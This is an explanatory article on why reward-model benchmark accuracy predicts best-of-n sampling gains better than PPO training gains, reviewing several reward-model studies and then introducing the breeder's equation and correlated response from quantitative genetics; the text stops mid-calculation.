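# Why reward-model accuracy predicts gains from best-of-n sampling better than gains from reinforcement learning: an account from breeding theory

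## Reward models and two ways of using them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers of language models build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and because no formula exists for most of what they want from a response, such as helpfulness. The language model being improved is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the responses to a given prompt. The number that the reward model assigns to a response is called the proxy reward, and the true quality that this number estimates is called the gold reward.

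Developers use a reward model in two main ways. They can sample several responses from an unchanged policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, or they can train the policy until it produces high-scoring responses by itself.

### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which an annotator has marked one response as better. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and trains the whole network until the better response in each pair tends to get the higher number.

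The link between scores and choices comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimizing the average of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. That loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by two. Its slope is steep for pairs in the wrong order and almost flat for pairs already far apart in the right order, so the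 misranked pairs have the most influence on training.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it. A proxy reward of 3.1 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Evaluators usually test a finished reward model on pairs of responses that it did not train on, where the better response is already known. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, makes the test harder by offering one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The prompts cover areas such as factual errors, mathematics and safety, and the responses come from 20 language models and some human writers.

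Pairwise accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders two responses, so a model that scores the better response slightly higher gets the same credit as one that scores it much higher. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it only relative to a stated distribution of response pairs. Benchmark pairs come from a mixture of other models, whereas during training a reward model scores only what the current policy writes. If the benchmark responses differ a lot from the policy's, the benchmark accuracy can be misleading.

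### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler use. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article and n is 16. The policy writes 16 summaries, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the summary with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. The method takes more computing time than writing a single summary, because the policy also writes 15 that the user never receives.

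Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, but it amounts to a new policy because high-scoring responses reach the user more often. The usual measure of how much this policy differs from the old one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and identical distributions have a divergence of zero. An OpenAI explainer gives the formula for a simple case. If one keeps sampling until a response falls inside a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Restricting a policy to a subset with an original probability of 1% therefore gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

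For best-of-n the divergence follows from a short argument about ranks. Line up all possible responses by proxy reward and give each a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw from the policy lands anywhere on this line with equal probability. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ where the original density was 1. The divergence is the winner's average value of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n. The result is

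KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Same divergence as keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | about 1 response in 2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | about 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | about 1 in 22,000 |

This formula doesn't depend on the reward model. At n = 16, an excellent reward model and a useless one move the policy equally far, differing only in direction. The formula also grows very slowly with n, which is why OpenAI describes best-of-n as suitable only for a small amount of optimization. And since the density never exceeds n, no response can become more than n times as likely as it was, so a response that the policy would write once in a million attempts is still rare after best-of-16.

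Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and they show how far below it the true value can fall. Their example is a policy with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Always choosing the better output gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and no number of samples can push it higher. The formula, however, gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. The gap arises because the same response can be drawn more than once. Repeats are rare for long free-form answers at ordinary values of n, since any exact wording is extremely improbable, so the formula is close to exact there.

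### Training against the score

The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a loop in which the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then adjusts the weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the rest less so. The adjusted policy responds to the next batch, and a run may go through thousands or even millions of batches.

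"Better than expected" needs a baseline, and the common algorithms differ mostly in where they get it and in how they restrain each step.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward to expect, and clips its objective so that one update gains nothing by shifting a probability too far.
- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average score of the others.
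- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group, but subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation.

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO gives the last an advantage of 4, because the other three average 2. GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.6, because its score is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean of all four.

Most such training with a reward model also includes a KL penalty. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy and subtracts from the proxy reward a multiple of the divergence between the current policy and that copy. The penalty helps preserve the model's existing abilities and discourages it from producing odd text that happens to score well. The strength of the penalty varies a lot. Malik and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in their main PPO runs, while Lambert notes that many developers who train models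 to reason, using automatic checks of the answer instead of a reward model, have dropped the penalty.

With the penalty in place, the ideal end point of training has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues quote. It is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β the penalty coefficient, and the results rescaled to sum to one. In theory, then, training also reweights the starting distribution, but the weights are enormous. At β = 0.05, a reward one point higher multiplies a response's odds against another by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. No practical number of samples from the starting policy would include the responses that such weights favour. Training has to approach them gradually, through policies that produce responses the starting policy would almost never have produced.

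Best-of-n sampling selects once, from a fixed distribution. A larger n makes the selection stricter but doesn't change the distribution the candidates come from. Reinforcement learning selects repeatedly, and each round changes the distribution that the next round samples from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) draws the same contrast between best-of-n, which searches close to the initial policy, and reinforcement learning, in which each step modifies the policy that the previous step produced.

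If a reward model slightly overrates a confident tone, best-of-16 will favour the more confident answers among those the starting policy already gives. Reinforcement learning will make confident answers more common, so the next batch will include some that are more confident than any in the first. After enough rounds, the reward model will be scoring a kind of text that its annotators seldom compared. Any accuracy figure measured on the starting policy's responses will then describe a different population from the one being scored.

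### A stand-in for human judges

To study either method, researchers need to know the gold reward of the responses it produces, which is hard to measure using human judgements. The differences of interest are often small, so each estimate takes many judgements, and tracing a curve over a training run takes many estimates.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treating its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies alone. Because the gold model can score any response at negligible cost, they could track both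 rewards throughout and look for overoptimization, the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design on a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on those labels.

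Such an experiment measures the gap between a proxy and another model, which may be smaller than the gap between a proxy and people. Human annotators contradict one another and themselves, whereas a gold model is consistent if it always prefers the response it scores higher (Aouad and colleagues also ran versions with artificial noise in the labels). In the work by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models, so the comparison cannot reveal any errors they share. Some researchers therefore use task scores as the gold reward instead, such as the share of mathematics problems solved or of programs that pass their tests. These scores are closer to the truth, but they exist only for tasks with checkable answers.

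### The puzzle

Experimenters generally find that a reward model's pairwise accuracy on a good benchmark is a strong guide to the gain from best-of-n sampling, but a much weaker guide to the gain from training a policy. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. This is surprising because one would expect a reward model that ranks responses correctly more often to be better for both uses. The two uses can even share the same reward model and starting policy.

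Animal and plant breeders faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They often cannot select on the trait they want, because it is costly to measure or appears too late, so they select on a correlated trait and hope the desired trait changes with it. They developed a theory of how much the desired trait changes in one generation, and found that the theory becomes less reliable over successive generations.

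## What experiments have measured

Testing how well benchmark scores predict best-of-n results takes little compute, because the same batch of responses can be reused for any number of reward models. Reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for each reward model, and often several. The largest best-of-n comparison below therefore covers 113 reward models, while no training comparison covers more than 17.

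Most of these experiments report the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses that researchers obtained by using it, calculated across several reward models. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1. The gap at issue is the correlation for best-of-n minus the correlation for reinforcement learning, ideally with the same reward models in both.

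### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested both uses on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on example answers to follow instructions. For the best-of-n test, this policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations covering mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and open-ended requests. The researchers then calculated what the policy would have scored if each of 113 reward models had chosen its answers. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the policy's resulting average score was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variance in outcomes. The factuality part of the benchmark correlated most strongly with the overall result, and the mathematics part was especially informative about mathematics and programming.

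The 0.87 is so high partly because the 113 reward models covered a wide range of benchmark scores, which makes almost any relationship easier to see. The policy was also fairly weak, and its responses varied a lot in quality. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies first, but too many of those policies' 16 responses were already correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tasks, where the policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. For each reward model, they reported the best version of the policy saved at any point in training, across a variety of settings. The table shows seven of the 17. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

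| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, highest benchmark score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched, second-lowest score | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matched, lowest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Poor model, trained on reversed preferences | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Worst model, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on a different model from the policy | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
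| Trained on different prompts from those in PPO | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Nine of the reward models were "matched", meaning they came from the same Tulu series as the policy and were trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A reward model had to be reasonably good to reach this range, but a better one brought no further gain.

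The mismatched reward models did much worse in reinforcement learning. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. These three had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet the policies trained against them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the shortfall. The mismatch is smaller than it may sound, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy differ only in their training after the shared base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

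The best-of-16 test showed that these three reward models could tell good Tulu responses from bad ones. Their weakness appeared only in training. It may have arisen as the policy's responses changed, or the scores may have been a poor training signal from the start, for instance because they varied too little across the policy's responses to the same prompt (low reward variance). The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

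In the published scores for all 17 reward models, the benchmark has a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the best-of-16 result and 0.72 with the PPO result. Those figures depend heavily on three reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad by reversing preferences in the training data. Without them, the correlation is 0.65 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO, because the highest-scoring models are the mismatched ones. Among the nine matched models, the correlations are 0.71 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO.

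The large gap between the last two figures rests on little evidence. Dropping the matched model with the lowest benchmark score reduces the best-of-16 correlation from 0.71 to 0.35. The PPO scores differ by at most 1.2 points, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily change their order. Reporting the best saved version of each policy probably shrinks the differences further, since it hides any decline later in training. The safest reading is that benchmark scores separated bad reward models from adequate ones in both uses, but did not identify the best of the adequate ones in PPO.

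Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced RewardBench 2 with other benchmarks. Scores on all of them correlated well with best-of-16 results and weakly with PPO results.

### Reward models with deliberate errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled the quality of their reward models by training ten on the same 112,400 preference pairs and reversing a different fraction of the labels for each. Every model then served once as the gold reward model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The policy and all the reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the results did not depend on a mismatch of lineage.

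The researchers measured success by dividing the rise in gold reward after optimizing against the proxy by the rise after optimizing against the gold reward model itself with the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as a perfect one. They ran PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n with n = 1,280, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, far more than that of the best-of-16 sampling in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

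Accuracy on the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with the best-of-n outcome and 0.610 with the PPO outcome. The Pearson correlations were 0.752 and 0.640. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n being a more local and stable way to optimize. The gap appeared even though n was large, so it does not require best-of-n to be a very light form of selection.

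The gap changed when accuracy was measured again on the benchmark's prompts with new responses, sampled from one language model at a time.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-1,280 | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |

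The gap between the two correlations disappears when researchers measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, mostly because the best-of-n correlation falls by 0.109. The PPO correlation rises by only 0.038, so the result is little evidence that accuracy predicts training well once it is measured on the right responses. The fall in the best-of-n correlation is odd, since best-of-n sampling chooses among the policy's own responses. It may happen because two samples from the same policy are often close in quality, which makes accuracy on such pairs a noisier measure.

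Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised both correlations slightly. With five responses, the average accuracy over all ten possible pairs had a correlation of 0.656 with the best-of-n outcome and 0.671 with the PPO outcome, compared with 0.635 and 0.642 with two responses. Accuracy did not predict the best-of-n outcome better than the PPO outcome with either number of responses.

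Wen and colleagues also tested which comparisons between responses best predict the outcome of optimization. They ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test sets whose better and worse responses came from chosen parts of the ranking. A reward model's accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted the best-of-n outcome. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy at telling top responses from middling ones. They attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further, which makes more of its later responses resemble the best ones in the original ranking, so errors among those responses matter more. A single accuracy figure averages over the whole ranking, so it can hide poor accuracy near the top.

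The correlations also varied with the subject of the prompts. Accuracy on programming prompts correlated at 0.717 with the best-of-n outcome on those prompts and at 0.527 with the PPO outcome. For mathematics, the correlations were 0.610 and 0.145. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately. PPO updates one set of weights using all the prompts, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt can affect its answers to another. As the researchers reworded a larger share of the test prompts, the PPO correlation weakened steadily, while the best-of-n correlation changed less.

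The size of the gap is not stable even within this one experiment. In a separate set of runs, Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty:

| KL penalty | Spearman, PPO | Pearson, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.698 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.535 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.746 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

A moderate penalty improved the Spearman correlation, perhaps because it kept the policy nearer its starting point. At a penalty of 0.05, the Pearson correlation almost equalled the 0.752 for best-of-n. These results should be read with caution, however, because the first row uses the same reward models and zero penalty as the main experiment, but its Spearman correlation is 0.484 instead of 0.610. That difference of 0.126 is nearly as large as the original gap of 0.143.

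All 90 combinations come from just ten reward models, so the data are less plentiful than they look. Those models differ only in how many of their labels were wrong, and the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. Commercial and open reward models are more likely to share systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers. In a smaller best-of-n test, Wen and colleagues compared reward models trained on different portions of the data and found a much lower correlation than among models that differed only in architecture and size.

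### Strict and lenient ways of scoring

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems with two policies, one specialized in mathematics (MetaMATH-Mistral-7B) and one general (Llama-3-8B-Instruct). They measured the share of 500 problems that each policy solved with best-of-64 sampling. They then trained the policies with PPO, using ten of the reward models for the specialized policy and nine for the general one.

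Kim and colleagues were mainly interested in benchmark design, so they compared 16 ways of building a test from right and wrong solutions. The mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench made a poor test. People wrote the right solutions, which average 219 tokens (word fragments), while a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, which are longer. A reward model can therefore do well just by favouring short answers. One small reward model ranked 95% of the pairs correctly, but only 20% after they had GPT-4o rewrite the right solutions in a fuller style. In best-of-64 sampling with the general policy, that model had the worst result of the 14 reward models.

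The better designs used several right and several wrong solutions from a variety of language models. Two of them contained the same material, three right and three wrong solutions per problem, and differed only in scoring. The strict method gives credit only if every right solution scores higher than every wrong one. The lenient method counts the share of the nine right-wrong pairs that are in the correct order, which is ordinary pairwise accuracy. The published results give these Pearson correlations for the reward models that Kim and colleagues put to both uses:

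| Test | Specialized policy, best-of-64 | Specialized policy, PPO | General policy, best-of-64 | General policy, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Three right, three wrong: strict | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Three right, three wrong: lenient | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

A bad benchmark predicts the results of neither best-of-n sampling nor PPO. A good benchmark with strict scoring predicts best-of-64 results extremely well and PPO results somewhat less well. With lenient scoring, it predicts the two almost equally well. The difference under strict scoring makes sense because best-of-n keeps a single response, so one overrated wrong answer can ruin the result, and strict scoring penalizes that error. PPO learns from all the responses in a batch, including those ranked in the middle. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that PPO depends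 more on a stable learning signal than on getting the strict order right.

They also found that the strict method tracked overoptimization more closely than any other design for the specialized policy, but the lenient method predicted PPO results better. They measured overoptimization by drawing larger and larger best-of-n samples, so a test that tracks it well will tend to suit best-of-n.

Best-of-64 sampling and PPO differed far more in the size of the reward model's effect than in how they ranked the reward models. For the specialized policy, best-of-64 scores ranged from 26% to 56% across reward models, while PPO scores ranged only from 26% to 30%. The general policy showed nearly the same contrast. A score near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so much of the variation in the PPO results could be chance, although using the same problems for every policy reduces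 this somewhat. Such noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is perfect. Some of the gap between the correlations of 0.98 and 0.86 may therefore arise because these PPO runs had little effect, rather than because accuracy matters less for training.

A larger benchmark supports the value of strict scoring for best-of-n. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) built tests from 3,197 real user prompts covering 49 kinds of situation. One test used pairs, and the other required the reward model to score a winning response above every response in a list of losers. Results on the second test generally correlated better with results from best-of-5 sampling. Results on the original RewardBench correlated poorly with the same best-of-5 results, so accuracy on an unsuitable set of pairs can fail to predict the results of even very mild selection. Zhou and colleagues did not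 run PPO because of its cost and instability, so their findings apply only to best-of-n.

### A training result that accuracy did predict

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found more support for accuracy as a predictor of training results. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between the responses of two anonymous language models. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, put the trained models on the same website and collected 12,190 votes. Of the many measures they tried, accuracy on the human-preference pairs best predicted how the trained models fared, with a reported Pearson correlation of 77%.

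The training method here was direct preference optimization (DPO), so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that accuracy is a weak guide to training. Unlike PPO, DPO does not use a reward model to score new responses during training. It takes existing pairs of responses and adjusts the policy so that the preferred response in each pair becomes more probable relative to the other.

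Frick and colleagues had the untrained policy write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a response from a randomly chosen rank, as the rejected one. The policy was then trained on these fixed pairs, so the reward models never scored responses it wrote after training began.

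In that respect the experiment resembles best-of-16 sampling followed by training the policy to imitate the winners. It involves a single round of selection, even though the weights change afterwards. We would therefore expect a high correlation here if accuracy predicts gains from single-round selection well, but that correlation is little evidence about PPO. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization and may require a reward model with different properties.

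The 77% is also imprecise. With nine reward models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 20% to 95%, and the researchers had picked the best of many measures. The trained policies' Arena scores were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216, most with a margin of error of about ten points. The untrained policy scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored lower than the untrained one, though within the margin of error.

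In the same experiment, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes among these strong reward models, which is further evidence that the choice of test pairs matters. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories were more informative than its average. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when they gave more weight to low category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

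### Results from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge responses in light of an individual user's preferences, found the opposite pattern. Its ranking of reward models correlated more strongly with their ranking in PPO (Spearman correlation of 0.371) than with their ranking in best-of-n sampling (0.257). Two other personalized benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.086 for best-of-n, and their correlations for PPO were 0.029 and 0.143.

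These numbers are too coarse to overturn the earlier results. All six are odd multiples of 1/35, the pattern that a ranking of six items produces, so the comparison probably involved only six reward models. Swapping two neighbours in such a short ranking can change the correlation by about 0.06, so two swaps could account for the whole difference between 0.257 and 0.371. The result still counts against any claim that accuracy always predicts best-of-n better. It also shows that the best-of-n correlation can be low when quality is hard to judge.

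*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that, for reward models that work with images and text, higher accuracy on preference pairs again did not always lead to better best-of-n selection. Retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. Ranking the benchmark pairs evidently required different abilities from ranking the policy's own captions, even though the policy had not changed.

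### How large the gap is

The table compares experiments that used the same reward models for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The figures for Wen and colleagues and for *Personalized RewardBench* are Spearman correlations and the others are Pearson correlations, so differences within each row matter more than differences between rows.

| Experiment | Best-of-n | PPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
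| Malik and colleagues, all 17 reward models | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Malik and colleagues, nine matched models | 0.71 | −0.26 | 0.97 |
| Wen and colleagues, benchmark responses | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Wen and colleagues, the policy's own responses | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Kim and colleagues, specialized policy, strict | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Kim and colleagues, specialized policy, lenient | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
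| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

Three teams found a gap of between 0.12 and 0.19 when they used a wide range of reward models and a reasonably good test. The gap is unlikely to be a quirk of a single set-up, because the teams used different policies, values of n from 16 to 1,280, and different gold rewards (a mixture of task scores, another reward model's scores, and the share of mathematics problems solved). In the RewardBench 2 data, where the gap is 0.19, benchmark scores account for about 83% of the variance in best-of-16 results and 51% of the variance in PPO results. Accuracy is therefore still informative about training, mainly because it identifies reward models that are too poor to use.

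The size of the gap is much less certain, and so is whether it always exists. It shrinks to almost nothing with lenient scoring or with the policy's own responses, but is very large among only the adequate reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment. Developers usually choose among adequate reward models, so this last comparison is closer to their problem, but it also has the least data.

Part of the gap may come from noise in the training results. PPO adds randomness that best-of-n sampling doesn't have, and in two of the three experiments the trained policies ended up with similar scores. Both would lower accuracy's correlation with PPO results even if accuracy mattered equally for both methods. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the gap remains. Noise is a poor explanation for the results of the mismatched reward models, though. The three built on Llama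 were the best selectors of the 17, but the policies trained with them finished at least three points below every policy from the matched group.

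## How breeders predict a change in a trait they did not select

If dairy farmers breed only from the cows that give the most milk, the milk will probably contain less fat in the next generation, even though nobody selected cows for fat. Breeders can estimate both changes before any calf is born by using quantitative genetics, the theory of traits that many genes each affect slightly. They need only a few statistics about the population and don't have to know what any particular gene does. *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics* (Falconer and Mackay, 1995) is the classic textbook account.

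### What offspring inherit

An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the copies come in different versions called alleles. An animal's phenotype is the value of a trait that a breeder can measure, such as a cow's yearly milk yield. If a cow gives 9,000 kg in a herd that averages 8,000 kg, some of the extra milk comes from her alleles and some from good feed, good health or luck, but she passes only alleles to her calves.

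An animal's breeding value is the sum of the average effects of its alleles on a trait, expressed as a deviation from the population mean. Each parent passes on a random half of its alleles, so a calf's expected deviation is the average of its parents' breeding values. The breeding value excludes genetic effects that depend on particular combinations of alleles, because reproduction breaks up those combinations.

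Heritability, written h², is the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of phenotypes. If it is 0.25, a quarter of the variance in the trait comes from differences in breeding value. Heritability is specific to a population and its current environment. For example, moving a whole herd into identical barns would raise the heritability of milk yield without changing any genes, because differences in housing would no longer add to the variation.

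### The breeder's equation

The selection differential, S, is how far the mean of the selected parents exceeds the mean of the population they came from. The response, R, is how far the mean of their offspring exceeds that same population mean. The breeder's equation connects the two:

R = h²S

The derivation predicts breeding value from phenotype with a straight line. The slope of the best such line is the covariance of the two (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of the phenotype. The non-inherited part of the phenotype is unrelated to the breeding value, so the covariance equals the variance of breeding values, and the slope is h². An animal 1,000 kg above average therefore has an expected breeding value of h² × 1,000 kg. Averaging over the selected parents gives h²S, which is also the expected deviation of their offspring.

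Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, gives an example with five parents from a population with a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3. Their phenotypes are 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32, which average 37. The selection differential is 7, so the expected response is 2.1. But suppose these parents have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 offspring, in that order. Weighting the same five parents by number of offspring lowers the selection differential to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.4, because the parents with the lowest phenotypes contribute most of the next generation.

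The equation requires the relationship between parents and offspring to be close to a straight line. If it curves, two groups of parents with the same mean can have offspring with different means. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces elements of the equation to Karl Pearson's 1903 writings and credits Jay Lush with popularizing it in 1937.

### Three things that determine the response

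A selection differential of 500 kg might result from strict selection in a uniform herd or mild selection in a varied one. Breeders therefore divide it by the standard deviation of the phenotype to get the selection intensity, i. For a trait with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, i depends only on the share of animals the breeder keeps. It is 1.27 for the top 25%, 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.06 for the top 5%.

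Write σ_P for the standard deviation of phenotypes and σ_A for that of breeding values. Since S = iσ_P, the response is h²iσ_P. And since h is σ_A/σ_P, this equals i × h × σ_A. The h in the middle is the correlation between an animal's phenotype and its breeding value. A breeder can replace it with the correlation for any other score, which gives a more general equation:

response = selection intensity × selection accuracy × genetic standard deviation

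Selection accuracy is the correlation between the score a breeder selects on and the true breeding value. It differs from a reward model's pairwise accuracy. The table gives the selection accuracy of several scores for a trait with a heritability of 0.25, calculated with the formulas in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*.

| Score used to judge an animal | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phenotype of one half-sibling | 0.13 |
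| Phenotype of one full sibling | 0.25 |
| Its own phenotype | 0.50 |
| Mean of 5 offspring | 0.50 |
| Mean of 20 offspring | 0.76 |
| Mean of 100 offspring | 0.93 |

A bull gives no milk, but a breeder can still judge him by his sister's yield or, with more patience, by his daughters'.

Better scores usually take more resources per candidate, which leaves fewer candidates to choose from. Suppose a breeder can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. If the breeder measures 500 animals once each, the top 10% become parents, and the selection intensity is 1.75. If the breeder measures 100 animals five times each, the top half become parents, and the intensity is about 0.8. Suppose also that heritability is 0.1 and that only a fifth of the variance in single measurements comes from lasting differences between animals. The repeated measurements then raise selection accuracy from 0.32 to 0.53,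 but the response is still about a quarter smaller because the loss of intensity outweighs the gain in accuracy.

### Adding a second trait

Now suppose the breeder selects on trait X and wants to know what will happen to trait Y. The selected parents' breeding values for X are above average by i × h_X × σ_AX, as before. If breeding values for X and Y are correlated, the parents' breeding values for Y will probably differ from the average too. The slope for predicting one breeding value from the other is r_G × σ_AY/σ_AX, where r_G is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the two breeding values in that population. Multiplying the two expressions cancels σ_AX and leaves i × h_X × r_G × σ_AY. Finally, σ_AY equals h_Y × σ_PY, so the correlated response is

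CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

- **CR** is the expected change in the mean of Y after one generation.
- **i** is the selection intensity on X, averaged over fathers and mothers.
- **h_X** and **h_Y** are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- **r_G** is the genetic correlation between X and Y.
- **σ_PY** is the standard deviation of the phenotype of Y.

The product h_X × r_G is the selection accuracy of X as a score for Y. Correlated response is therefore a case of the general equation above in which the score is another trait.

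The formula also has a symmetry that experimenters can check. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) point out in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that selecting X by one standard deviation should change Y, in its own standard deviations, by as much as selecting Y would change X. The size of the change should be the same whether selection is upwards or downwards. They expect this to hold in the first generation, but not necessarily later.

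### Milk yield and fat content

Walsh gives figures for milk yield and fat percentage in pairs of cows and their daughters. The standard deviation is about 825 kg for yield and 0.33 percentage points for fat percentage. A daughter gets half her alleles from her mother, so doubling the covariance between mothers and daughters gives the variance of breeding values. The resulting heritabilities are 0.23 for yield and 0.64 for fat percentage. Comparing one trait in mothers with the other trait in daughters gives a genetic correlation of −0.36, close to the −0.38 that textbooks often quote for cattle.

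Suppose a farmer breeds from the top 5% of cows by yield and uses bulls chosen without regard to milk. The selection intensity is 2.06 for the cows and zero for the bulls, an average of 1.03. The expected response in yield is

1.03 × 0.23 × 825 kg = 195 kg

and the correlated response in fat percentage is

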